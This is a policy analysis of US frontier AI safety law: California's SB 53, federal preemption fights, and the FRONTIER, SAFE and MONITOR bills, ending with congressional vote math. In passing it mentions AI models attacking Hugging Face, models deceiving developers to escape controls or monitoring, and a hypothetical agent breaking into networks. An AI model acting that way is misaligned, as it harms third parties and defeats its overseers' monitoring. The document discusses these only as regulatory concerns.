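In September, OpenAI faced an accusation that fits SB 53 much better. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI has broken its own framework, which SB 53 penalises. A court would still have to decide what OpenAI had promised in its framework, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

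California has begun to set up outside checks on AI. Moses describes a 2026 law, SB 813, that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and another, AB 1405, that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 whether to go further. The options include compulsory verification, emergency shutdown powers and wider incident reporting.

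*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, but SB 53 didn't require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack, which was the sort of evidence legislators needed.

### Accepting federal standards

SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to deal with catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer then tells the office that it will follow the federal text instead.

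A developer that chooses to report incidents under a federal standard designated by California violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. If CAISI, the federal testing unit, published voluntary advice on reporting incidents and California designated it, a developer that had chosen to use it could owe a state penalty for not following it. The developer could avoid this by going back to California's own procedure.

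The substitution covers only incident reporting, so the developer would still need a framework and release reports. New York's version is similar, but the developer must send the state a copy of each incident report when it files the report with the federal government. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act only if that standard also required independent audits.

The existing federal instruments don't fit well. The White House accord covers monitoring and audits but has no published rules on reporting incidents. The administration has kept its framework for reviewing models secret, so a state could hardly tell companies to follow it. The warning system that the SI Force is building for breaches and jailbreaks might eventually qualify, if officials publish what companies must report.

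### The attempt to override state laws

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws in 2025. In May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Senators tried to save the ban by shortening it and tying it to federal funding, but on July 1 they voted 99–1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, joined the majority once they knew they had lost. An attempt to put similar language in that year's defence bill also failed.

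Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones". The order, which remains in effect, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their funding from a $42 billion broadband programme, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.

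The task force has existed since January 2026. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face a challenge, and Moses writes that the task force is targeting California's laws. However, the task force isn't known to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. The funding threat depends on the list that the Commerce Department failed to produce by its March deadline.

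The Justice Department's main move was to join a lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026. xAI had sued the state that month over a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed companies to correct for differences between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027, removing most of what the parties disputed.

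The federal government could count that as a success, though Colorado's legislators were already trying to revise the law before the suit. The case gives little guidance on SB 53, which has nothing to do with discrimination. xAI's free-speech claim against Colorado would be easier to adapt, since SB 53 forces companies to publish their views on risk. California could answer that governments often require businesses to disclose facts about dangerous products.

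On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt unduly burdensome state AI rules and bar states from regulating how companies develop AI. States could still enforce general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. Congress has not enacted the recommendations, although several bills before it include preemption terms.

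### Why the order needs Congress or the courts

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal laws and treaties override state law, but a President's instructions alone do not. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that authority.

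By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, but that provision gives the executive order no extra legal force, because the order isn't a federal law in that sense.

The administration therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law breaks some existing rule. One theory in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Under that ruling, a state law isn't unconstitutional simply because companies in other states have to change what they do.

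Congress controls federal spending, and it has to state the conditions on a grant clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. It created the broadband programme in 2021 to build internet connections, so a state that lost money over SB 53 could argue that Congress never made AI policy a condition. Even if a threat to withhold the money is legally weak, it may work on a state that needs the money soon and doesn't want to wait for a court.

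### One national rule or state authority

The case for a national rule is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule affects users in Texas who can't vote for California's legislators. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few companies could give up that much of the market. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no state emergency office can match. If a model helped attack several states at once, separate reports to three state offices would be a poor way to organise the response.

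The complaint about 50 conflicting state laws is weaker for frontier developers than elsewhere in AI policy. The three laws share nearly all their definitions, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day one. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard". The American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The agreement among states could break down if California alone adopts shutdown powers.

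The case for state authority is also practical. Until Congress passes its own safety law, removing the state laws would leave frontier developers with no general duty to publish a framework or follow it. States can also correct mistakes sooner than Congress. Within a year, a gap had emerged in the incident reporting rules of California's SB 53, and New York and Illinois had already chosen shorter deadlines. The same gap in a federal law might last for a decade.

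Much of the disagreement is about what would replace the state laws. A federal statute with the Illinois audit rule and a better definition of an incident could satisfy many people who now defend the state laws. A federal ban on state rules without any federal duties would leave only companies' voluntary commitments.

### California as a customer

California can also set terms as a buyer. On March 30, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Companies seeking state contracts would have to explain and vouch for their policies on illegal content, harmful bias, civil rights and free speech. Like the GSA clause, a certification would bind a vendor only once it is in the vendor's contract.

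The order came less than a month after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also directed California's information security chief to review such federal designations independently, so that state agencies could keep buying from a company the state considered safe.

State purchasing rules are harder for the federal government to block than a statute like SB 53. The White House recommendations would leave states free to decide how they buy and use AI, and courts generally don't apply preemption when a state is acting as an ordinary customer. But in 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already governed. California could more easily defend requirements for how a chatbot in its benefits office handles private data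 than a refusal to buy from a developer because of how it trains models for everyone else.

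## The safety bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would make federal law require much of what frontier developers now do voluntarily. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up outside evaluations of the most advanced models, and the government could block a dangerous one. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Only six months earlier, the leading House proposal would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

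### Audits in exchange for a pause on state laws

That proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on advanced models. It was a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call reported that two more members of each party joined them. The draft was 269 pages long, and DLA Piper found that it included text from several older bills on subjects such as education, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centres. Title I of the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* covers frontier models.

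Under Title I, a large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes these duties as a national standard based on the best state laws. In return, developers would be exempt from state rules on AI development for three years.

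The auditors would be independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed to check AI companies. They would audit each large developer twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and the draft would shield them from some lawsuits. If one missed danger could bankrupt a small audit firm, few firms would take the work without this protection, but it also removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be thorough.

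Developers could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that delayed a required audit by 30 days might owe $30 million, thirty times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

The draft also defined incidents more broadly than the states do in one respect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have had to report incidents even if they caused no actual harm. That could have covered the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which fell outside SB 53. But the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws cover.

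Few of the affected groups liked the bargain. House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry, civil society and labour groups among the opponents, but called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. The libertarian Cato Institute identified the draft's effects on free expression as a subject for further study.

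One objection to the preemption is that California's law was already in force, whereas some of the federal duties would depend on rules the Commerce Department had yet to write. If those rules were weak or late, states could not step in until the three-year preemption ended. Supporters could answer that it was temporary, so Congress would have to show results before seeking more preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act

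Obernolte introduced the frontier part separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. It lists the main changes from the draft as a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a public registry, narrower preemption and a new emergency power.

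The July bill would sort developers by annual revenue. Its lightest duties start at $50 million and its heaviest apply above $5 billion, according to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The largest companies would also have to do everything required of smaller ones. The duties include registration, a published safety framework, a yearly outside audit and model cards, which are short public descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails.

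Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors and write their conflict-of-interest rules. GAO, Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry they check (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026).

The emergency power would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, violating such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges. The department would no longer have to use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, but it could act only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic. The flaw in Fable 5, which many experts considered minor, might well not have met that standard.

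Another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the Under Secretary's post. That official would have to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, run a licensing system, decide what auditors must examine, and define when a developer's changes to a model count as a "substantial modification". The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. This would fill the post sooner, but the official overseeing the country's most powerful AI companies would owe the job entirely to one cabinet member.

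### Trahan's November revision

On November 19, Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the July bill's uniform national standards with minimum ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that she added a new category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor without people. The revision keeps independent evaluators and has a Commerce Department Office of AI Security oversee them. It would also let officials issue corrective orders, which require a repair, instead of having to choose between a shutdown and doing nothing.

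Trahan may have lost her main ally over the change on state law. Obernolte co-led the July bill but has not formally joined the new one. Trahan says they are still talking.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three current proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards for the models themselves. The government could check that a developer has a framework, that the framework covers the required subjects and that the developer follows it. But companies would set their own danger limits. One could decide that a model is too dangerous to release if it helps a novice make a known virus, while a competitor could set a higher limit. Like SB 53, the law would mostly enforce promises that companies chose to make, though with much larger penalties.

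### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision. They followed it with a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, and Maloy's support makes it the only one with a formal sponsor from each party.

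The government would do the testing itself, with evaluators who work inside the AI companies. The United States already supervises nuclear power in a similar way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the staff they oversee. An on-site evaluator can see how engineers routinely handle worrying results, which a yearly auditor would probably miss.

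These evaluators would test a model both before the company deployed it internally and before its release. The earlier test matters because a developer's staff use its best models first, often for months. A law that applied only at release would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face.

Models would also have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency orders to halt one. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill provides civil penalties for violations and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

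Under the most unusual provision, CAISI, the federal testing unit, could require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to its research. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". For example, CAISI might make a developer set a limit on the computing power for its next training run, or keep a person in charge of each major research decision. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

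Supporters of pacing worry that a company could go through several generations of models before anyone outside had finished testing the first. A limit would give evaluators time to catch up, but it would be hard to administer because there is no agreed unit for capability. Computing power is much easier to measure, but it is only a rough guide to capability, as with the thresholds in the state laws. An American limit would also not bind foreign competitors, so its benefit depends partly on how far behind they are.

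Most of the act would not apply until 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it on March 1, 2027, the testing and standards would begin around September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the act's biggest problem. Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that changed how officials in Washington viewed AI risk, only eight months before the draft appeared. The sponsors have a practical reason for some delay, since the government must hire evaluators and write standards before it can enforce them. The sponsors could shorten the delay by starting with the dangers CAISI already tests for, such as hacking.

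### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a full licensing law. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, it would replace an unpublished framework and phone calls from officials with a published procedure.

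In September, Schiff (2026) had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation could make every AI company accept truly independent monitors, an idea he praised. He compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

An earlier Senate bill would have required approval before advanced AI systems were sold. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and barred advanced systems from interstate commerce until they met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

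### The Senate negotiators' draft

A different Senate effort would still override state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a negotiators' draft that Reuters had reported. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and preempt state AI laws. By October 9, a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, possibly the same effort, was far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

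A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. What counts as reasonable can change as models improve, without a new statute. But a company may learn what the duty required only after something has gone wrong and a court has reviewed its choices. Negligence law already lets many injured people sue, so a federal duty would add most if a regulator could enforce it before anyone was hurt.

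On September 16, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, wrote to Senate leaders demanding, at a minimum, binding government safety standards, compulsory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. SAFE meets all three demands. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of the demand for binding standards, and the Senate draft does not meet the demand on state law.

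### The proposals compared

A dash means the comparison doesn't cover that point, though the bill may still have a rule on it. The revenue tiers, reporting deadline and penalties for FRONTIER come from the July version.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million; most duties only for large ones | Revenue tiers from $50 million, with the top tier above $5 billion | Frontier models, including those in internal use | Advanced models before release | AI companies |
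| Who tests | Private auditors, twice a year | Licensed private evaluators, every year | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent evaluators | — |
| Power to block | Court injunctions only | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model | Commerce can block a release or order a halt | No release without approval | Government can block unsafe models |
| Standards | Commerce may set minimum quality standards | Minimum requirements for frameworks; no binding safety standards | Binding, set by the government | — | Duty of care |
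| Incident reports | To federal and state regulators; smaller developers have 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required | — | — |
| Liability | Up to $1 million per violation per day; shield for auditors | Same daily penalty; up to $10 million for violating an emergency order | Liability to third parties for a model's unintended actions; civil penalties | — | Duty of care |
| State law | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | July: national standard; November: floor | Floor | Stronger laws remain | Overrides state AI laws |
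| Start date | — | — | Emergency power almost immediately; most measures after 18 months | — | — |
| Sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | July: Obernolte and Trahan; November: Trahan | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) | Senate negotiators |
| Status in early December | FRONTIER has replaced its frontier provisions | July text introduced as H.R. 9925; revision published November 19 | Discussion draft published December 2 | Announced December 3 | Reported in September |

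### One release under each proposal

Suppose each proposal has become law as its sponsors drafted it and is fully in force. A developer with $8 billion in annual revenue plans to release a new closed model on March 1, 2029. In the developer's own tests, the model sometimes breaks into a simulated power company without human help. The developer has added a filter that blocks most requests for such attacks, and believes this is good enough.

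Under the June draft, the developer could release the model on schedule if it had followed its own risk plan. Its auditors visit twice a year, so they might have come in December, before the final tests, and not be due again until June. If the company had promised in its plan not to release such a model without outside testing, and then skipped the testing, the government could seek daily penalties and an injunction. California could not act under SB 53 during the three-year block.

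The revised FRONTIER Act would also let the release go ahead by default. The developer would publish a model card and have a licensed evaluator check its work. If the evaluator got past the filter in an afternoon, officials could issue a corrective order, and if an attack seemed imminent, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model. California would still require a safety framework from the developer, and Illinois would still require an independent audit.

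Under SAFE, government evaluators would start testing the model months earlier, perhaps in the autumn of 2028, before the company's own engineers could use it. If a federal standard required such a model to resist known jailbreaks, the developer would have to improve the filter before going further. CAISI could also limit how far the company let the model run the company's research. If the released model broke into a hospital's network while doing an ordinary job for a customer, the hospital could seek damages from the developer even though nobody had intended the attack.

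Under MONITOR, the developer would submit its evaluation and wait for approval. If officials had not approved the model by March 1, it would stay unreleased. Under the other proposals, the model would generally be released if officials missed their deadline.

Under the Senate draft, the developer's lawyers would probably spend the winter collecting evidence that the company had been careful, including records of each test and of why management thought a filter that blocks most attacks was enough. The government could still block the model, but the company would not also have to comply with state AI laws.

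### Licensing or a power to block

The argument for requiring approval before release is that some mistakes cannot be undone. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a later fine or suspension does little good. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do, and a licensing requirement makes them share that knowledge while the government can still refuse approval. Supporters can add that companies already face something close to a licensing requirement for models with strong hacking abilities, but without published criteria, which a statute could provide.

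Opponents answer that a regulator gets the blame when it approves something dangerous but rarely when it holds back something useful. Officials therefore tend to delay, which itself reduces safety when defenders could be using the model. The power to approve models also gives an administration a way to reward friends and punish critics, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that worry harder to dismiss.

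Both sides need good tests. A licence requirement would delay safe models by a few weeks, and it would give little protection unless officials could tell them from dangerous ones. A power to block models would require less routine work from officials, but they would have to notice the danger in time. A fixed review period would limit the delay from licensing. Congress tried something similar for medicines in 1992, when it let the Food and Drug Administration collect fees from drug makers to speed up its reviews.

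A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to be able to switch their models off and to preserve evidence after failures. Its sponsors are Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies able to shut down their agents will release products faster. The ability to shut down a model would help if it visibly misbehaved, but not if a criminal quietly asked it for help.

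Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. His concern is plausible because a statute can narrow the government's options, especially if its emergency test is stricter than the one in export law.

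### Government or private evaluators

The best argument for private evaluators is that nobody yet knows how to prove a model safe. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* observes that a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the strongest independent work and depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensing system would guarantee them customers and draw in investment. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules will fall behind the technology, while competing verifiers can keep improving their methods.

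The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, leans toward government testing instead. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

The small number of developers is a serious problem for the competitive model. An evaluator that offends one of five clients has lost a fifth of its market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many that later failed. FRONTIER's conflict-of-interest rules and GAO's yearly reports respond to this danger. Having the regulator assign evaluators would be a stronger remedy, because developers couldn't choose a lenient one.

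Government evaluators don't need to please a client, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that a private firm may never see. But AI companies pay the experts they need far more than the government does. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement will bind companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Under SAFE, understaffing could delay releases or lead to rushed tests. Evaluators who answer to the Commerce Secretary may also find it hard to fail a model that the White House wants released.

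The two approaches could work together. CAISI could test AI models for hacking and weapons risks, where secrecy matters most, and licensed firms could check whether a company follows its own procedures.

### Who pays when a model causes harm

SAFE's liability rule would give developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought to require. It would also help victims, who would otherwise find it hard to prove negligence. A company attacked by someone else's AI agent has no contract with the developer and is unlikely to learn which safety test the developer skipped. The penalties in FRONTIER go to the government, not to the company that lost its data. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, would attach consequences to a developer's other duties.

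The main objection is that a developer doesn't control everything its model does. Suppose a customer removes the safeguards from an AI agent, gives it a password it shouldn't have and tells it to "get the data by any means". If the agent then breaks into a system, the developer may not have intended it, and most people would blame the customer. Courts would need a way to divide responsibility, and a badly drafted rule could push developers to refuse legitimate work such as security testing.

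Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $20 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so once the damage would bankrupt it, the threat of a larger judgment gives it no further reason to be careful. Congress addressed this problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required reactor operators to carry financial protection, limited their total liability and had the government share the risk. A similar scheme for AI would be difficult to price because insurers have no record of comparable losses. This is the best reason to use liability alongside testing rather than in place of it.

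### Smaller and open-weight developers

Compliance costs burden small companies most. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 10% of a year's revenue from a company that brings in $50 million, and 0.1% from one that brings in $5 billion. FRONTIER addresses this with its tiers. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said in the Ripon Advance report on the bill that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Under the June draft, smaller frontier developers would have had to publish a report with each release and disclose serious incidents, but not undergo audits.

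Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a third LessWrong essay, points out that the June draft would not cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, the company of the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. A second test based on computing power or money spent on training would close that gap without covering ordinary start-ups. Neither kind of threshold does much for a small business that builds on another company's model, because the business may still have to wait for that model to be approved.

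Developers of open-weight models can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so an emergency halt would do little beyond stopping new downloads. This strengthens the case for testing these models before release. It also makes a broad liability rule much harsher for their developers, because strangers can remove the safeguards and run the models on their own computers. A developer facing unlimited claims for what those strangers do would probably stop publishing weights.

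Defenders of open models say this would hurt researchers and companies that want to inspect a model or keep their data on their own machines, and that users would turn to Chinese alternatives that American evaluators cannot reach. Their argument is strong for models no more dangerous than those anyone can already download, but much weaker for the first open model that can, for example, break into a power company unaided. Sponsors could write that distinction into the liability rule by holding open-weight developers responsible for dangers they should have found before release, but not for every later modification.

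## Whether Congress will pass a safeguards law

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027, but they can't pass a safeguards law alone. They need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and then either President Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto. A narrow law on incident reporting or testing has about an even chance of passing before that Congress ends in January 2029. A law that lets the government stop a dangerous model has perhaps a one-in-four chance.

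### From committee to the President

The current bills lapse in January, so committees must start again. A committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and a markup, the session at which members amend and vote on a bill. Stan reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a markup before the August 2026 recess to concentrate on child safety.

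The majority party's senior member usually becomes chair. Among Democrats, that is Maria Cantwell of Washington at Senate Commerce, a sponsor of the COPIED Act on content labels, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey at House Energy and Commerce. Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). She may not favour the strictest bill, since in 2024 she urged Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier safety law.

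Democrats disagree about whether AI needs its own committee. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported in September that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a dedicated Senate panel to coordinate policy. In late November, the party's senators were still debating how best to set guardrails quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint committee of both chambers, with more oversight by the existing committees, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Van Hollen made the proposal while running against Chuck Schumer for Senate leader, and he lost on December 1.

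A new committee could build expertise and stop several chairs from claiming the same bill, but those chairs would have to give up some of their authority. A new committee also can't do much without the power to send bills to the floor. The House's climate committee of 2007 to 2010 held hearings but could not write legislation, whereas the Senate's Intelligence Committee can. Setting up an AI committee with full powers could easily take the first months of 2027.

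The table covers the stages after committee and assumes that every member votes and that Democrats stay united. Its Senate figures and thresholds come from Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* The House total is approximate because a few results were still undecided in early December.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | About 260 | None |
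| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56, including two independents | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 260 | About 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

House leaders could lose about 40 Democrats and still pass a bill, so the House is the easiest step. The Senate is harder because of the filibuster, which lets 41 senators prevent a vote by refusing to end debate. Schumer has not committed to keeping or abolishing it. Mesa, in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, expects it to survive, partly because Trump could still veto bills until January 2029 if it were abolished. A rules package from Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, would let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. That could help an AI bill a great deal, but the package needs 67 votes.

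Four Republican senators have already backed some form of binding AI legislation. Josh Hawley has proposed federal approval for advanced systems, John Kennedy has proposed a compulsory shutdown mechanism, and Cruz and John Thune have proposed a duty of care with a power to block models. But the four don't agree on one bill, and Cruz and Thune want to override state laws. A bill that did so would need another Republican vote for every Democrat who rejected federal safeguards on those terms.

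Once a bill reaches Trump, he can sign it, veto it, or do nothing, in which case it generally becomes law after ten days (not counting Sundays) if Congress is in session. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. An override looks remote, but going from four Republican senators to the eleven needed may be easier than it seems. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four might attract a dozen or more, because so few senators sit in the middle.

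### What each side would accept

Most of the people with influence over a deal now accept some federal role, but they disagree about how strong it should be and what should happen to state laws. The right-hand column is partly inferred from their bills and past positions.

| | What they want | Likely terms on state law |
|---|---|---|
| White House | A light national standard and voluntary cooperation | Broad preemption |
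| Democratic leaders | Independent testing, liability, and protection from data-centre electricity costs | A federal minimum, perhaps with fewer duplicate reports |
| Republicans in favour | Shutdown duties, standards for AI agents, or checks on the strongest models | Divided: Hawley opposed the 2025 ban on state laws, while Cruz backed it |
| Republicans against | Few rules, so that American companies stay ahead of China's | Broad preemption with few federal duties |
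| Largest developers | Duties close to their present practice | One rule for frontier models |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | Size thresholds, and no liability for strangers' modifications | Preemption, since they have fewer lawyers to follow many state laws |
| Safety groups | Binding standards and compulsory evaluation | Mostly a federal minimum; LawAI would accept narrow preemption |
| States | Freedom to go further than Congress | A federal minimum, or recognition of equivalent federal reports |

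Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). But his administration has forced a model off the market, and the signatories of his September accord accepted that its steps might become law. A statute that codified the accord and overrode state laws would let him claim credit for both safety and deregulation. Democrats have promised many investigations, however, and his spokeswoman Lauren Bis told Stevenson that he was willing to work with them, but not if they pursued "sham investigations".

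Democratic leaders have other priorities too. Schumer has emphasised the effect of data centres on energy bills, while Lori Trahan's office told Reuters that she would push for independent testing and clearer liability. Van Hollen wanted "enforceable guardrails today", followed by a long-term framework. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan goes much further and wants an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has also called for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence.

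Calls for a pause can make a testing law look moderate, which may win it Republican support. They could also split Democrats, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft did in June. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group of Democrats seeking a compromise and another wanting sweeping regulation. If five senators held out for a pause, Schumer would need nine Republicans to end debate.

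Republicans are just as divided. In the House, Mike Lawler of New York has joined Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, on the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Cruz, by contrast, proposed in 2025 letting AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal regulations. He now says his talks with Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar are about catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, so he may accept strict rules for a short list of dangers. Klobuchar has said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test their models, Stan reported, and control of the tests was the main dispute in the talks.

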